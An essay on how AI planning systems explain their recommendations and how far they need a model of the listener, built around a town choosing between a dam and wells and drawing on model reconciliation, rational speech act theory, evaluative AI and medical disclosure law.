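| What the system tells the farmer | Dam | Wells | What he now ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7.5 | Wells |
| River | 10 | 13.5 | Dam |
| Road | 11 | 7.5 | Wells |
| Power | 10 | 8 | Wells |
| River and road | 11 | 13.5 | Dam |
| River and power | 10 | 14 | Dam |
| Road and power | 11 | 8 | Wells |
| All three | 11 | 14 | Dam |

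Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if the recommended plan has the lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model. The shortest complete explanation here is that wells lower the river. The other two facts together do not make a complete explanation.

Simpler methods do worse. If the system told the farmer only about differences that concern the option it recommends, he would hear only about the road, and the dam would look even more expensive than before. Telling him every difference would work with three of them, but a real planning model might differ from his in hundreds of ways.

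A short explanation can also stop working when the listener learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch, so its plan has no separate crouching step. A person who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm. Telling her only that it can't move unless its arm is tucked makes the plan look sensible. But if she later learns that it must also crouch, the plan will puzzle her again, because she doesn't know that tucking makes it crouch and would expect a separate action.

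The same thing could happen in the valley if moving the road cost 3.8 instead of 1. The system would still prefer the dam, at 13.8 against 14 for the wells. If the farmer were told only about the river, he would agree, because he would see 10 for the dam and 13.5 for the wells. If a neighbour then mentioned the road, his figure for the dam would rise to 13.8 and he would prefer the wells again. To prevent this, the system would have to tell him about both the river and the power price at the outset. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can undo it, and they give a separate search for the shortest explanation of that kind.

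Model reconciliation provides a better argument for premise 2 than the wet floor does, because the system can correct beliefs about things that aren't in its own model. Suppose the council member knows everything the system knows but has also heard a false rumour that the dam would flood the school. If she adds 4 to the cost of the dam, it comes to 15 against 14 for the wells, so she prefers the wells. She only needs to hear that the school will stay dry. A system without information about her could describe every consequence of the dam and never mention the school, since nothing happens to it. Telling people more can make up for their ignorance, but a system can't deny every false thing they might believe.

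The procedure has a narrower aim than the town's system. It stops as soon as the farmer ranks the options as the system does, when he still doesn't know about the road. If he drives his cattle along that road every morning, he would surely want to be told. Chakraborti and colleagues regard the omission as an advantage, comparing it to the way doctors give patients less detail than they give other doctors, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. That is reasonable if the purpose is to make a decision intelligible, but a system that leaves the decision to the listener can't assume it has told him enough once he agrees with it.

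It also matters which of the listener's beliefs the system corrects. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning systems that work alongside people, describes correcting the person's estimate of the robot's model. With Fetch this makes little difference, because the correction is about Fetch. But the farmer could accept that the system counts lost river water against the wells and still think the system is mistaken. He would then understand its recommendation but still favour the wells.

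*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends the method to problems that have no solution, where the person doesn't see why. For example, the council member might ask for a scheme that floods nothing and leaves the river alone. The system would then look for the corrections that show her why no such scheme exists.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested their searches on three standard planning domains, one of which is about stacking blocks. They used no human participants and instead produced each "human" model by deleting conditions and effects at random from the planner's own. In the block-stacking problems and in a second domain, the two models differed in ten ways, and the shortest complete explanation contained between one and three corrections. In the third domain, the models differed in five ways and the explanation needed four or five corrections, so it was little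 or no shorter than a list of every difference. The search also slows down quickly as the differences increase. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and 6,850 seconds, nearly two hours, with ten. They offer a faster approximate version that doesn't guarantee a complete explanation.

These results show that an accurate listener model can make explanations much shorter, but not that anyone understands the shorter ones better. Random deletions probably don't resemble people's mistakes, which tend to be related to each other, as the farmer's are. The method also assumes that people can work out the best plan from a corrected model as well as the planner can. The farmer can do this when he has two numbers to compare, but hardly anyone could do it for a long plan.

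### Helping someone decide

In Harding and colleagues' own account, the listener's goals matter as well as his beliefs. An explanation is good to the extent that it helps him do better at whatever he has to decide. They adapt the rational speech act framework, which models conversation as speakers and listeners reasoning about each other. In their model, someone has asked why a fact is so, and the speaker can reply by citing one or more of its causes. She chooses her reply by predicting what a literal listener, who takes it at face value, will do. A pragmatic listener then works out why she chose that reply rather than another.

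```
Literal listener:    P0(w | m)  ∝  Prior(w) if m is true in w, otherwise 0
His choice:          π0(a | m)  ∝  exp( βL · Σw P0(w | m) · R(a, w) )
Value of m to him:   U(m, w)    =  Σa π0(a | m) · R(a, w)
Speaker:             PS(m | w)  ∝  exp( βS · [U(m, w) − Cost(m)] )
Pragmatic listener:  PL(w | m)  ∝  Prior(w) · PS(m | w)

Goodness(m, w)  =  Σa πL(a | m) · R(a, w)  −  Σa πPrior(a) · R(a, w)
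```

Here w is a possible world, m is a message and a is an action. R(a, w) is the reward for taking action a in world w, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The two β terms measure how reliably each character picks the best option, and a character with infinite β always does. Cost(m) is the effort of producing and understanding the message. The last line compares how well the pragmatic listener does after hearing the explanation with how well he would have done without it.

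One of their cases is easy to calculate. Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause. He also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before, and he thinks it equally likely that this is a second cause. He plans to apologise for being late and wonders whether to apologise for the birthday too. The rewards are as follows:

| | Lateness is the only cause | Lateness and the birthday are both causes |
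|---|---|---|
| Apologise for lateness only | 1 | −1 |
| Apologise for both | −1 | 1 |

Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she has time to mention one cause. The only actual cause is lateness. This example sets both β terms to infinity and ignores the cost of speaking.

"Because you were late" is true in both worlds, so a literal listener learns nothing from it. He chooses at random between the two apologies, and his average reward is 0. "Because you forgot his birthday" would convince him that both were causes, so he would apologise for both. That earns 1 if they were and −1 if they weren't. Alice therefore mentions the birthday only when it was a cause, and otherwise mentions the lateness. A pragmatic listener knows this, so when he hears "because you were late", he concludes that the birthday was not a cause, apologises for the lateness and earns 1. Without an explanation he would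 have averaged 0, so the goodness of Alice's answer is 1.

Her answer names a cause that Bob already knew about. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl also depends on what the listener knows, but it excludes this answer because it requires an explanation to cite something new to the listener. A system that records what it has told each person and avoids repeating it might also drop this answer, even though Bob needed it.

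Bob learns from what Alice leaves out, and the farmer will do the same. If a report on the wells covers money and flooding but doesn't mention the river, he will conclude that the river is safe, as he already believed. To foresee this, the system has to predict what he will infer from what the report omits as well as from what it says.

The rewards represent the listener's purpose. In another case, a house with a thatched roof burns down in a drought, and Bob asks why because his own roof is thatched. He would replace it if he knew that thatch causes fires. This fire needed both thatch and drought. Citing either cause rules out the same number of the possibilities Bob is considering, but Harding and colleagues show that citing the thatch is more useful to him. With βL set to 1, Bob has a 73% chance of replacing his roof if Alice cites the thatch and a 58% chance if she cites the drought.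 This advantage depends on Bob sometimes failing to make the best choice, because if he always made it, either answer would lead him to replace the roof.

The account's formulas contain the listener's beliefs, his options and what he stands to gain or lose, which seems to support premise 2 very strongly. But Harding and colleagues recognise that a speaker often doesn't know what decision her listener faces. For those cases they substitute a game in which the listener picks one factor to change and wins if changing it would alter the outcome. This gives every listener the same generic goal.

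The substitute predicts which causes people cite surprisingly well. Suppose the probability of thatch is 0.1 and the probability of drought is 0.6. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is a drought (0.6), and changing the weather makes a difference only when the roof is thatched (0.1), so the speaker should cite the thatch. If either is enough to start a fire, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought (0.4), and changing the weather makes a difference only when there is no thatch (0.9), so she should cite the drought. Several groups of psychologists have found that people do prefer the unusual cause when an outcome needs both and the usual one when either would do. A speaker can apparently select causes much as people do without knowing what her listener is trying to achieve.

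The model is less successful with listeners like the farmer, who gives no probability to worlds in which wells lower the river. "The river will fall because of the wells" is then false in every world he considers, and the first formula gives no result. Harding and colleagues also assume that the listener already has all the relevant concepts and is unsure only how they fit together. They acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce something the listener had never thought of, but leave such cases to future work. Some people who ask why also have no decision to make. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter paper by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, mentions scientific inquiry as a case where the model needs further philosophical work.

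### Evidence from people

Shvo and colleagues cite experiments that Slugoski and colleagues published in 1993, in which participants adapted their explanations to what they thought the listener believed. This supports the idea that theory of mind plays a part in ordinary explanation, but it is weaker evidence that a reliable explainer needs it. People use theory of mind in almost every conversation, so the fact that they use it to explain doesn't tell us how well they could explain without it. Adapting an explanation to a listener also doesn't necessarily improve the listener's understanding.

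Model reconciliation may produce several shortest explanations, all equally good according to the theory. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that people in user studies nevertheless value such explanations differently. If a fact about the river and a fact about taxes would each correct the farmer's ranking, the search ranks them equally, but he may well prefer one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting designers give each correction a different weight, though someone would still have to find out which weights suit the farmer.

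Even a correct record of someone's beliefs may not be enough. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a user study that shares its main title with the 2017 paper, points out that a model of the listener is still hard to use, because people have limited powers of reasoning and unstated preferences about explanations. This suggests that premise 2 may understate how much a system would need to know to explain things as well as possible.

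X-ToM, a system that explains the outputs of image-recognition programs, comes closest to a direct test of theory of mind in a machine. It explains through dialogue and learns to choose each explanation based on what the user wants to know, what the user understands about the machine and what the machine understands about the user. Its developers tested it on classifying images, recognising actions and estimating people's poses. In experiments with users, it did significantly better than the leading alternatives on measures of trust, reliance and satisfaction.

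The listener model may not account for all of this success. X-ToM also gives people a series of explanations in a conversation, which might help by itself because a user who is still confused gets another explanation. A fairer test would compare X-ToM with an otherwise identical dialogue that kept no model of the user. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether a listener understands the consequences of a choice.

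The formal accounts all assume that the system already has an accurate model of what the listener believes, and this assumption matters more than any of these difficulties. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to learn the human's model, but they take it as given so that they can study the rest of the problem. Some of the same researchers have since worked on how to explain when that model is unknown. A wrong model can be worse than none. Suppose the system's model of the farmer wrongly includes the river and leaves out only the road and the power price. The system calculates that he gets 10 for the dam and 13.5 for the wells, concludes that he already agrees with it, and gives no explanation. A standard report that mentioned groundwater to everybody would have given him the information he needed.

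## What has to be chosen when consequences are explained

Most of the theories behind premise 1 are about why something happened, but the town's system has to explain what would happen under each option. Someone who asks why the river is low has already picked out the fact that needs explaining, while someone who asks what the dam would do has said almost nothing about which effects to describe. The dam would cool the water downstream, put lorries on the valley road for two years, change the view from the church and have thousands of other effects, so the system has to choose which to mention.

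The argument still applies, because the listener can ask a why-question about each consequence, such as why pumping would lower the river. But he now supplies less of the question, so the explanation depends more on the system's information about his purposes.

### Four tasks

The system has to predict the consequences of each option, select the few worth mentioning, describe them in words the listener uses, and make sure the listener understands them. These tasks need different kinds of knowledge.

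| Task | The world | Human values in general | This person's aims | This person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Yes | No | No | No |
| Select | Yes | Yes | Yes, where he differs from most people | Mostly to save his time |
| Put into words | Yes, including the language | No | No | Only which concepts he has |
| Make sure he understands | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A prediction may have to include people, since how far the river falls depends on how much water households use. But they are included as part of the valley, not as readers of a report.

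Nobody told the farmer that the road would have to be moved, which is a problem of selection. An explainer relying on general knowledge of what people care about would list the road, probably below money and flooding, and a short report might end before reaching it. The farmer needs the road for his cattle, so for him it belongs near the top.

The system doesn't need to know that he expects the road to stay where it is. If he had already heard about the move, he would only lose a few seconds reading about it again. In their survey of explainable planning, Chakraborti and colleagues remark that the listener model only helps a system select the new information that is relevant to the user. Not knowing his aims does more harm, because the system may then leave out the one consequence that would have changed his mind. The system does need to know what he believes when he has heard a false rumour,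 like the one about the flooded school.

To choose its words, the system needs some idea of which concepts the listener has, and a category such as novice or expert will often be enough. Only the last task, making sure that the listener understands, requires information about his beliefs, because the system has to find out what he believes after the explanation. It could ask him then and would not have to predict his beliefs in advance.

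### Explaining consequences and justifying a recommendation

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, distinguish explaining why an AI system behaved as it did from justifying its behaviour as correct. Explaining the consequences of an option differs in a similar way from justifying a recommendation. The explanation succeeds if the listener's expectations become accurate, and the justification succeeds if the listener agrees. Either can succeed without the other. The council member might learn exactly what both schemes would do and still vote against the system's recommendation because she cares more about pasture than about the river.

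Model reconciliation is a way to justify a plan. In the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, an explanation is whatever lets the listener verify that the plan is at least as good as the alternative they have in mind, and the listener keeps asking questions until they are satisfied.

The road in the earlier example shows how this can go wrong. Hearing about the river was enough to make the farmer favour the dam. The system counted the road as only 1 against the dam, based on how much it matters to the town. But suppose moving the road would count as 5 for this farmer, because he would have to take his cattle the long way round. If he knew all the facts, he would count 15 against the dam and 14 against the wells, so he would choose the wells. The justification succeeds, but he supports an option he would reject if he knew how it would affect him.

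Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if further observations do not contradict the listener's mental model. They do not require the explanation to be correct, partly because an account of an AI's reasoning probably cannot be both completely faithful and readable by people. This test is too lenient for explanations of consequences. The wells would take years to lower the river, so nothing would contradict the farmer's belief that they are harmless until long after the vote. His expectations have to be accurate when he decides. The best check available then is whether they match the system's predictions, and that check is only as reliable as the predictions.

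### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes that systems stop defending recommendations. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When an audience of more than 100 people had to choose between them, only three preferred Bluster.

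Miller thinks most explainable AI behaves like Bluster. Even a contrastive explanation, which explains why the system chose A rather than B, gives only the case for A, so he calls it persuasive. His alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option and lets the person decide which options to examine. His prototype for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three but doesn't indicate which is right. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the prototype shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it.

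Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who had to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. They measured how strongly each feature of a house, such as its age, supported a price range:

```
weight of evidence = log [ Pr(feature, given this price range)
                           / Pr(feature, given the other ranges) ]
```

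A positive weight is evidence for the range, and a negative weight is evidence against it. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three ranges.

| What participants saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a right prediction | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
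| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three ranges | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score rewards people for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. Seeing the evidence for every range improved people's scores slightly and made them much less likely to share the AI's mistakes. But the researchers had chosen the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any method that makes people rely on the AI less. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for an AI that was right more than about 76% of the time, people would wrongly agree or disagree with it less often when they saw its recommendation than when they saw the evidence for every range. People might treat a better AI differently, though.

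The evidence could also mislead. For one house, all of it suggested a medium price, and everyone who saw it in a smaller follow-up study chose medium, although the true price was high.

Miller expected evaluative AI to demand more thought than a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, raises the same concern and adds that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Le and colleagues found no significant difference in time, and each group took about 18 minutes, but their task of pricing a dozen houses online is undemanding compared with a day in a clinic.

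A difficulty remains when the choice is between actions. A diagnosis or a house price is a matter of fact, so evidence counts for or against it in the same way for everyone. The new road counts against the dam for the farmer, but it might count in favour for someone with a shop on the new route. Miller lists determining what the people affected value among the criteria for good decision support, but acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help with this. Neither do the four other approaches he compares. The farmer could ask the system for the case against the dam and still not hear about the road, because someone or something has to choose which consequences to include.

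### What doctors must tell patients

A doctor can't describe everything an operation might lead to, yet the patient has to decide whether to have it. Courts have developed three main standards for which possible consequences the doctor must tell her about.

The oldest is the professional standard, which requires doctors to tell patients what responsible doctors normally tell them. Lord Diplock defended it in *Sidaway*, a 1985 British case. He argued that deciding which risks to mention takes as much professional skill as the rest of a doctor's work. He also thought volunteering a risk could only put patients off treatment they needed, though he assumed doctors would answer patients' questions.

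This standard belongs at level 1 of the scale of listener models. Doctors may consider the individual patient, but the standard requires them to say only what is customary, and the custom reflects the profession's idea of a patient. In the town example, the farmer would hear about the road if engineers usually mentioned roads.

A federal appeals court in Washington rejected this standard in *Canterbury v Spence* in 1972. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and feared that courts would mistake the lack of one for a custom of not telling patients. They also objected that the standard let doctors decide how much patients could know, when the choice of treatment belonged to the patient. But they thought it unrealistic to require doctors to discuss every risk, however unlikely.

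The judges decided that a doctor must disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, as far as the doctor knows or should know that position, would be likely to think it significant in deciding about the treatment. The judges recognised that the patient would be better off if the doctor had to disclose whatever that particular patient would find significant. They rejected that rule because the doctor would have to guess what the patient thinks, whereas a doctor's training and experience give some sense of how an average, reasonable patient would react.

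This standard starts from a generic listener, but it also refers to the patient's position, so it reaches level 2 or a little beyond. It would cover the farmer's road if the system knew, or should have known, about the cattle, because any reasonable person who used the road every day would want to know that the road was moving.

The standard is less useful for correcting the farmer's false belief about wells. Under *Canterbury v Spence*, doctors need not mention dangers that people of average sophistication know about, such as infection after surgery, or that the patient has already discovered. If most people in the valley knew that groundwater feeds the river, a system that followed the first exception could leave that out, and the farmer would be harmed because he knew less than his neighbours. California's courts have partly addressed this problem. Alexi's *What constitutes material information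 in medical malpractice cases?* quotes a 1981 decision under which a doctor may have to disclose more if he knows, or should know, that a patient has unique concerns or is unfamiliar with medical procedures.

In the UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the patient's diabetes created a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. She had told her doctor more than once that she was anxious about a vaginal delivery. The doctor did not mention the risk because she believed most women told of it would choose a caesarean against their own interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was severely injured.

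The UK Supreme Court kept the reasonable-patient test and added a second one from the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker*. Under the second test, a risk is also material if the doctor is or should reasonably be aware that this particular patient would be likely to find it significant. In *Rogers*, the patient was already blind in one eye, and the operation carried a risk of blindness in the other. The court also said that a doctor can't judge whether a risk is material from percentages alone. In an earlier case, chickenpox in pregnancy carried a risk of around 1% of significant brain damage to the baby, which a doctor might consider insubstantial even if the mother didn't.

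The second test requires roughly level 3, a record of what the patient has said and asked, together with her aims. It does not require level 4, because it concerns what she would think of a risk after hearing about it, whatever she believes beforehand. The court also imposed a duty that comes closer to level 4. The doctor must talk with the patient so that she understands her condition and her options, and bombarding her with technical information isn't enough.

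The judgment also explains why a system can't rely on the listener's questions to decide which consequences to explain. Patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it, so a rule that makes disclosure depend on questions fails those who need the information most. The farmer, likewise, wouldn't think to ask about a road he expects to stay where it is.

The doctor in *Montgomery* had a fairly good model of her patients. She correctly predicted how they would react to the risk and used that prediction to get the decision she thought best. The court allowed doctors to recommend a treatment, but only after making sure the patient knew the considerations for and against each option, so agreement that a doctor gets by withholding them doesn't count as an informed decision.

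These cases don't show that level 3 is enough for a good explanation, because courts are deciding when to blame a doctor and so ask only what she knew or should have known. If nobody had told the system about the cattle, it might be blameless for omitting the road, but the farmer would still be misinformed. *Canterbury v Spence* openly sets its standard below what would be best for the patient, to avoid asking too much of doctors. A machine with more time for each listener might reasonably be held to a higher standard.

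Someone has to select the options before selecting which consequences to explain. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient who had chest pains, because in her professional judgement they weren't appropriate. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board [2023] UKSC 26* (2023) describes the dispute as one between professional judgement and the patient's own circumstances, objectives and values. The court chose professional judgement, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains that the professional test determines which alternatives are reasonable and so which ones the doctor must discuss.

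That division makes sense where an alternative wouldn't work. It is less convincing where people disagree about what an option is for. Engineers might leave out a plan to drill fewer wells and ration water in August because it supplies too little water, while the farmer might accept rationing to keep the river level up. A system that took its list of options from the engineers would have made part of the farmer's choice for him.

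### When the system's concepts differ from the listener's

Once the system has chosen what to tell, it has to put it into words. A planner that learned about the valley from sensor data might track quantities that no hydrologist has named. One might combine the wetness of the gravel, the time since the snow melted and the pattern of pumping. If the prediction for August depended largely on that quantity, an accurate account of the planner's reasoning would have to mention it, but neither the farmer nor the hydrologist would know what it meant.

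If planners generally thought in such terms, someone would have to build a translator, which might need to know a good deal about how people think. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, such a translator may often be unnecessary, because very different minds studying the same world would arrive at many of the same concepts. A planner would then have concepts such as river and water table because they describe the valley well, even if it knew nothing about people.

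Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize part of this idea in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but use different latent variables, the unobserved quantities in their models. They ask when one agent's latent variables are guaranteed to be functions of the other's, so that translation is possible. A simple case shows how such a guarantee can arise. Let X1 and X2 be sets of readings from boreholes at opposite ends of the valley, and suppose that either set is enough to work out the level of the water table, W. A second agent uses a different variable, V, which accounts for everything the two sets have in common.

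```
Redundancy:   W = f(X1) = g(X2)
Mediation:    X1 and X2 are independent, given V
```

Given V, X1 and X2 are independent, so f(X1) and g(X2) are too. But f(X1) and g(X2) both equal W, so they are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so V must fix the value of W. Any agent that can explain why the two sets of readings rise and fall together therefore has the information it needs to talk about the water table, however strange its variables are. Real readings never fit such conditions exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results still hold when the errors are small.

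Those who argue that minds converge cite as evidence that people manage to understand each other's language, and that neural networks seem to contain a great deal of structure that people can interpret. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports a similar pattern between machines. Separately trained networks gave the same data different coordinates, but the distances between items stayed about the same.

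This evidence is weaker than it looks. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up human concepts from that writing rather than from the world it describes. Networks trained on the same data may agree because of the data. People also find it easiest to interpret the parts of a network that resemble their own concepts, and may overlook the rest. Finding a variable for the water table in a network trained only on rainfall and river gauge readings would be stronger evidence.

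The mathematics also applies only when both agents make the same predictions. But the town wants a planner that can predict things its people can't, and the concepts behind those extra predictions are the least certain to translate.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it helps mostly with finding words. The hydrologist and the planner might both have arrived at the concept of hydraulic head, but the farmer has never needed it, so the system would still have to know that it was talking to a novice. People can also share concepts but hold different beliefs. The farmer knows as well as the planner what a well and a river are, but he is wrong about how they are connected.

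## Explaining without a model of the particular listener

Premise 2 implies that a system can't reliably correct the farmer's mistake about wells unless it represents that mistake. A system that doesn't represent it could instead wait for him to ask, or say enough to correct every mistake he might plausibly be making. Its designers could also study farmers in advance and write one report that suits nearly all of them. Researchers have tried each of these approaches, some for decades, and each works much better for some gaps in understanding than for others.

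### Letting the listener ask

In the 1980s, most expert systems, which gave advice by applying rules collected from specialists, explained themselves with templates or ready-made text. Paris calls these "one-shot" explanations in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report on a University of Southern California project. A user who didn't understand one couldn't get another, because the program had no record of how it had put the text together.

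A listener model might have prevented some of these failures, but researchers who studied such models usually assumed the system already had a detailed and correct one. In *Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models* (1992), Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris objected that building one by hand for every user takes too long and is prone to error. They added that Karen Sparck Jones had questioned whether a program could acquire such a model automatically.

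Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, proposed relying on the user's reactions. Moore and Paris (1991) later summarized the procedure in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. The system starts with a goal, such as making the farmer aware that wells would lower the river. It searches a library of strategies, including contrast and analogy, for one that could achieve the goal, then breaks it into smaller goals until a single statement can meet each one. It then stores the whole plan, the strategies it passed over, and anything it assumed the listener knew.

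Suppose the system tells the farmer that pumping lowers the water table and therefore the river, and he replies that he doesn't see why. The system can check its plan, find that it assumed he knew groundwater feeds the river, and explain that connection. His reply prompts the check, so the system doesn't have to predict what he won't know.

People who don't understand an explanation often can't say what confused them. *Pointing* (Moore and Swartout, 1990) therefore describes a system that lets users point at the part of an explanation they want to ask about. This avoids much of the difficulty of working out what a vague question refers to, but it works only if the system has recorded the purpose of each part of the explanation.

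Moore's studies of real advice-giving support the general approach. She found that people who seek advice often don't understand the first explanation and frequently ask follow-up questions. Moore and Paris reused many of their strategies in programs for diagnosing faults in a space station and for helping doctors prescribe treatment in cardiac intensive care. This reuse suggests that the strategies are general, but it doesn't suggest that users understood more. Moore and Paris called for experiments on whether a system should polish an explanation before giving it or produce one quickly and adapt.

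Their system also had a user model. In one example, it advises a programmer to replace one command with another that can assign a value to any "generalized variable". According to the user model, this programmer doesn't know the term, so the system adds a definition. Moore and Paris left open whether the user model and the record of the dialogue are separate, and whether information should pass from one to the other. On the definition used here, a record that affects what the system says next is a level 3 listener model. Reactive explanation therefore counts against the need for level 4, but it doesn't show that a system can do without any information about the listener.

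### How much people model each other

People seem to manage with little modeling of their particular listener. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When Do Speakers Take into Account Common Ground?*, had speakers describe shapes on a screen to a partner. A speaker might see a small circle next to a large one while the partner saw only the small one, so the word "small" wouldn't help the partner. Speakers who had plenty of time used such words less when the partner couldn't see the comparison. Speakers under time pressure used them about equally often whether or not the partner could see it. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers plan from their own point of view and correct for the partner's afterwards, if they have time.

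Speakers are also poor judges of whether listeners have understood them. In *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked people to convey one particular meaning of ambiguous sentences by saying them aloud. The speakers overestimated how often listeners understood the intended meaning.

By contrast, Brennan, Galati and Kuhlen (2010) argue in *Two Minds, One Dialog* that speakers can quickly take a partner into account when the relevant fact is simple, such as whether the partner can see an object or has heard a story before. They call this a "one-bit" model because it needs only a yes or a no. In an experiment by Galati and Brennan, people told the same cartoon story three times, twice to one listener and once to another. They gave less detail to the listener who had already heard it than to the one who hadn't.

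Both sides agree that speakers don't usually work out everything their listener believes. They start with an explanation that takes little effort and repair misunderstandings as they appear. This is good evidence that not every explanation requires an elaborate listener model, but it may not apply to machines. A speaker who starts from her own point of view does well because her listener usually shares most of it. The planning system doesn't have this advantage with the farmer, especially if it learned about the valley from sensor data.

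Repair also needs someone to notice that something has gone wrong. A listener who can't find the circle will say so, but the farmer who hears that wells are cheap and don't flood anything has no reason to feel confused.

### Asking for the alternative

A listener can also question the recommendation itself. If the system recommends the dam, the farmer may ask, "Why not wells?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), by Benjamin Krarup and colleagues, develops a way to answer such questions. The system treats the question as a restriction on the plans it may consider, looks for a plan that satisfies the restriction, and compares that plan with the original. This method requires interpreting the question, but not working out why the person asked it.

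With only two options, the system has already done the calculation. The dam scores 11 on the common scale and the wells score 14, where lower is better. Suppose the council member then asks, "Why not wells that stop pumping in summer?" The system adds that restriction and plans again. If stopping in summer would spare the river, the wells lose the 6 points for lost river water, so their score falls to 8. Tanks to store water for the summer might add 5, making 13. The council member can now see that her idea is better than ordinary wells but still 2 points worse than the dam. Since the 6 points for lost river water reflect a judgement about what matters, she may also decide to weigh the items differently.

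An answer of this kind proves less if the system stops at the first alternative it finds. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that finding one higher-cost plan doesn't show that every plan of the kind the person had in mind would cost more. To show that, the system has to find the lowest-cost plan that meets the restriction.

Contrastive answers can reveal consequences that nobody asked about. To explain why wells lose to the dam, the system has to mention the river, because the 6 for river water makes the difference. The farmer would then learn of the link between wells and the river, although his question didn't mention it and the system had no record of his mistake. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues describe another method, in which users define properties that a plan may have and the planner works out which properties follow from others. If the farmer insisted on "floods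 no pasture", the planner could reply that every such scheme on its list also lowers the river in August.

These methods work less well than they first seem. The farmer asks "Why not wells?" because he disagrees with the recommendation. If the system recommended wells, or made no recommendation and left the choice to him, he would have no reason to ask. The reply about properties mentions the river only if someone has included the river in the list of properties.

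### What questions can and can't uncover

A system can use a listener's question, rather than a model of the listener, to work out what to explain. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask why the robot can't grasp "the greenish cup". A language model picks out the action and the object and compares them with the robot's own records. It checks whether the records include such objects, whether the robot could do what the user wants, whether it has located a green cup in the room, and whether something else has to happen first. The explanation comes from whichever check finds a disagreement between the user's question and the records.

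Besch and colleagues tested the method on a simulated copy of the robot, running each test case three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of unmet conditions. The second figure rose to 92% when they gave the language model a dictionary of the robot's odder labels, such as a product name for a kitchen cabinet. One of the researchers and a language model marked the answers, and no users have yet judged whether the explanations help.

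The robot has no formal model of its user, but Besch and colleagues acknowledge that it implicitly estimates one. Anyone who asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup presumably expects it to know that the cup is there. The question reveals this false belief, so the robot doesn't have to look for it.

Their method also lets the user correct the robot. If the robot says it can't act because the microwave is closed, and the user replies that it is open, the robot changes its records. That is sensible when the user can see the microwave door. If the planning system did the same when the farmer insisted that wells can't affect rivers, it would delete the fact he most needed to learn. A system that learns from its listener's objections therefore needs a way to judge which ones are likely to be right.

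The more serious difficulty, as the court recognised in *Montgomery*, is that people don't ask about consequences they don't suspect. Designers can make asking easier by having the system display a list that includes "river", "road" and "pasture", so that the farmer only has to recognise something he cares about and point to it. This is an improvement, but the designers would choose what to list. The farmer might also skip "river" under the heading "wells" because he is sure it doesn't concern him.

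### Serving every plausible listener

A system that can't tell which of several things its listener believes can look for an explanation that would work in every case. Sarath Sreedharan and others added this idea to model reconciliation in 2018.

The farmer is unaware of three facts, so he counts 10 against the dam and 7.5 against the wells. The system might instead be talking to his neighbour, who knows all three facts but wrongly believes that the town would have to rebuild the dam from its foundations before raising it. This belief adds 5 to her figure for the dam, so she counts 16 against the dam and 14 against the wells. She therefore prefers the wells, as the farmer does, but for a different reason.

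| What the system says | Farmer: dam / wells | Neighbour: dam / wells | Who now prefers the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 / 7.5 | 16 / 14 | Neither |
| Wells lower the river | 10 / 13.5 | 16 / 14 | The farmer |
| The dam needs no rebuilding | 10 / 7.5 | 11 / 14 | The neighbour |
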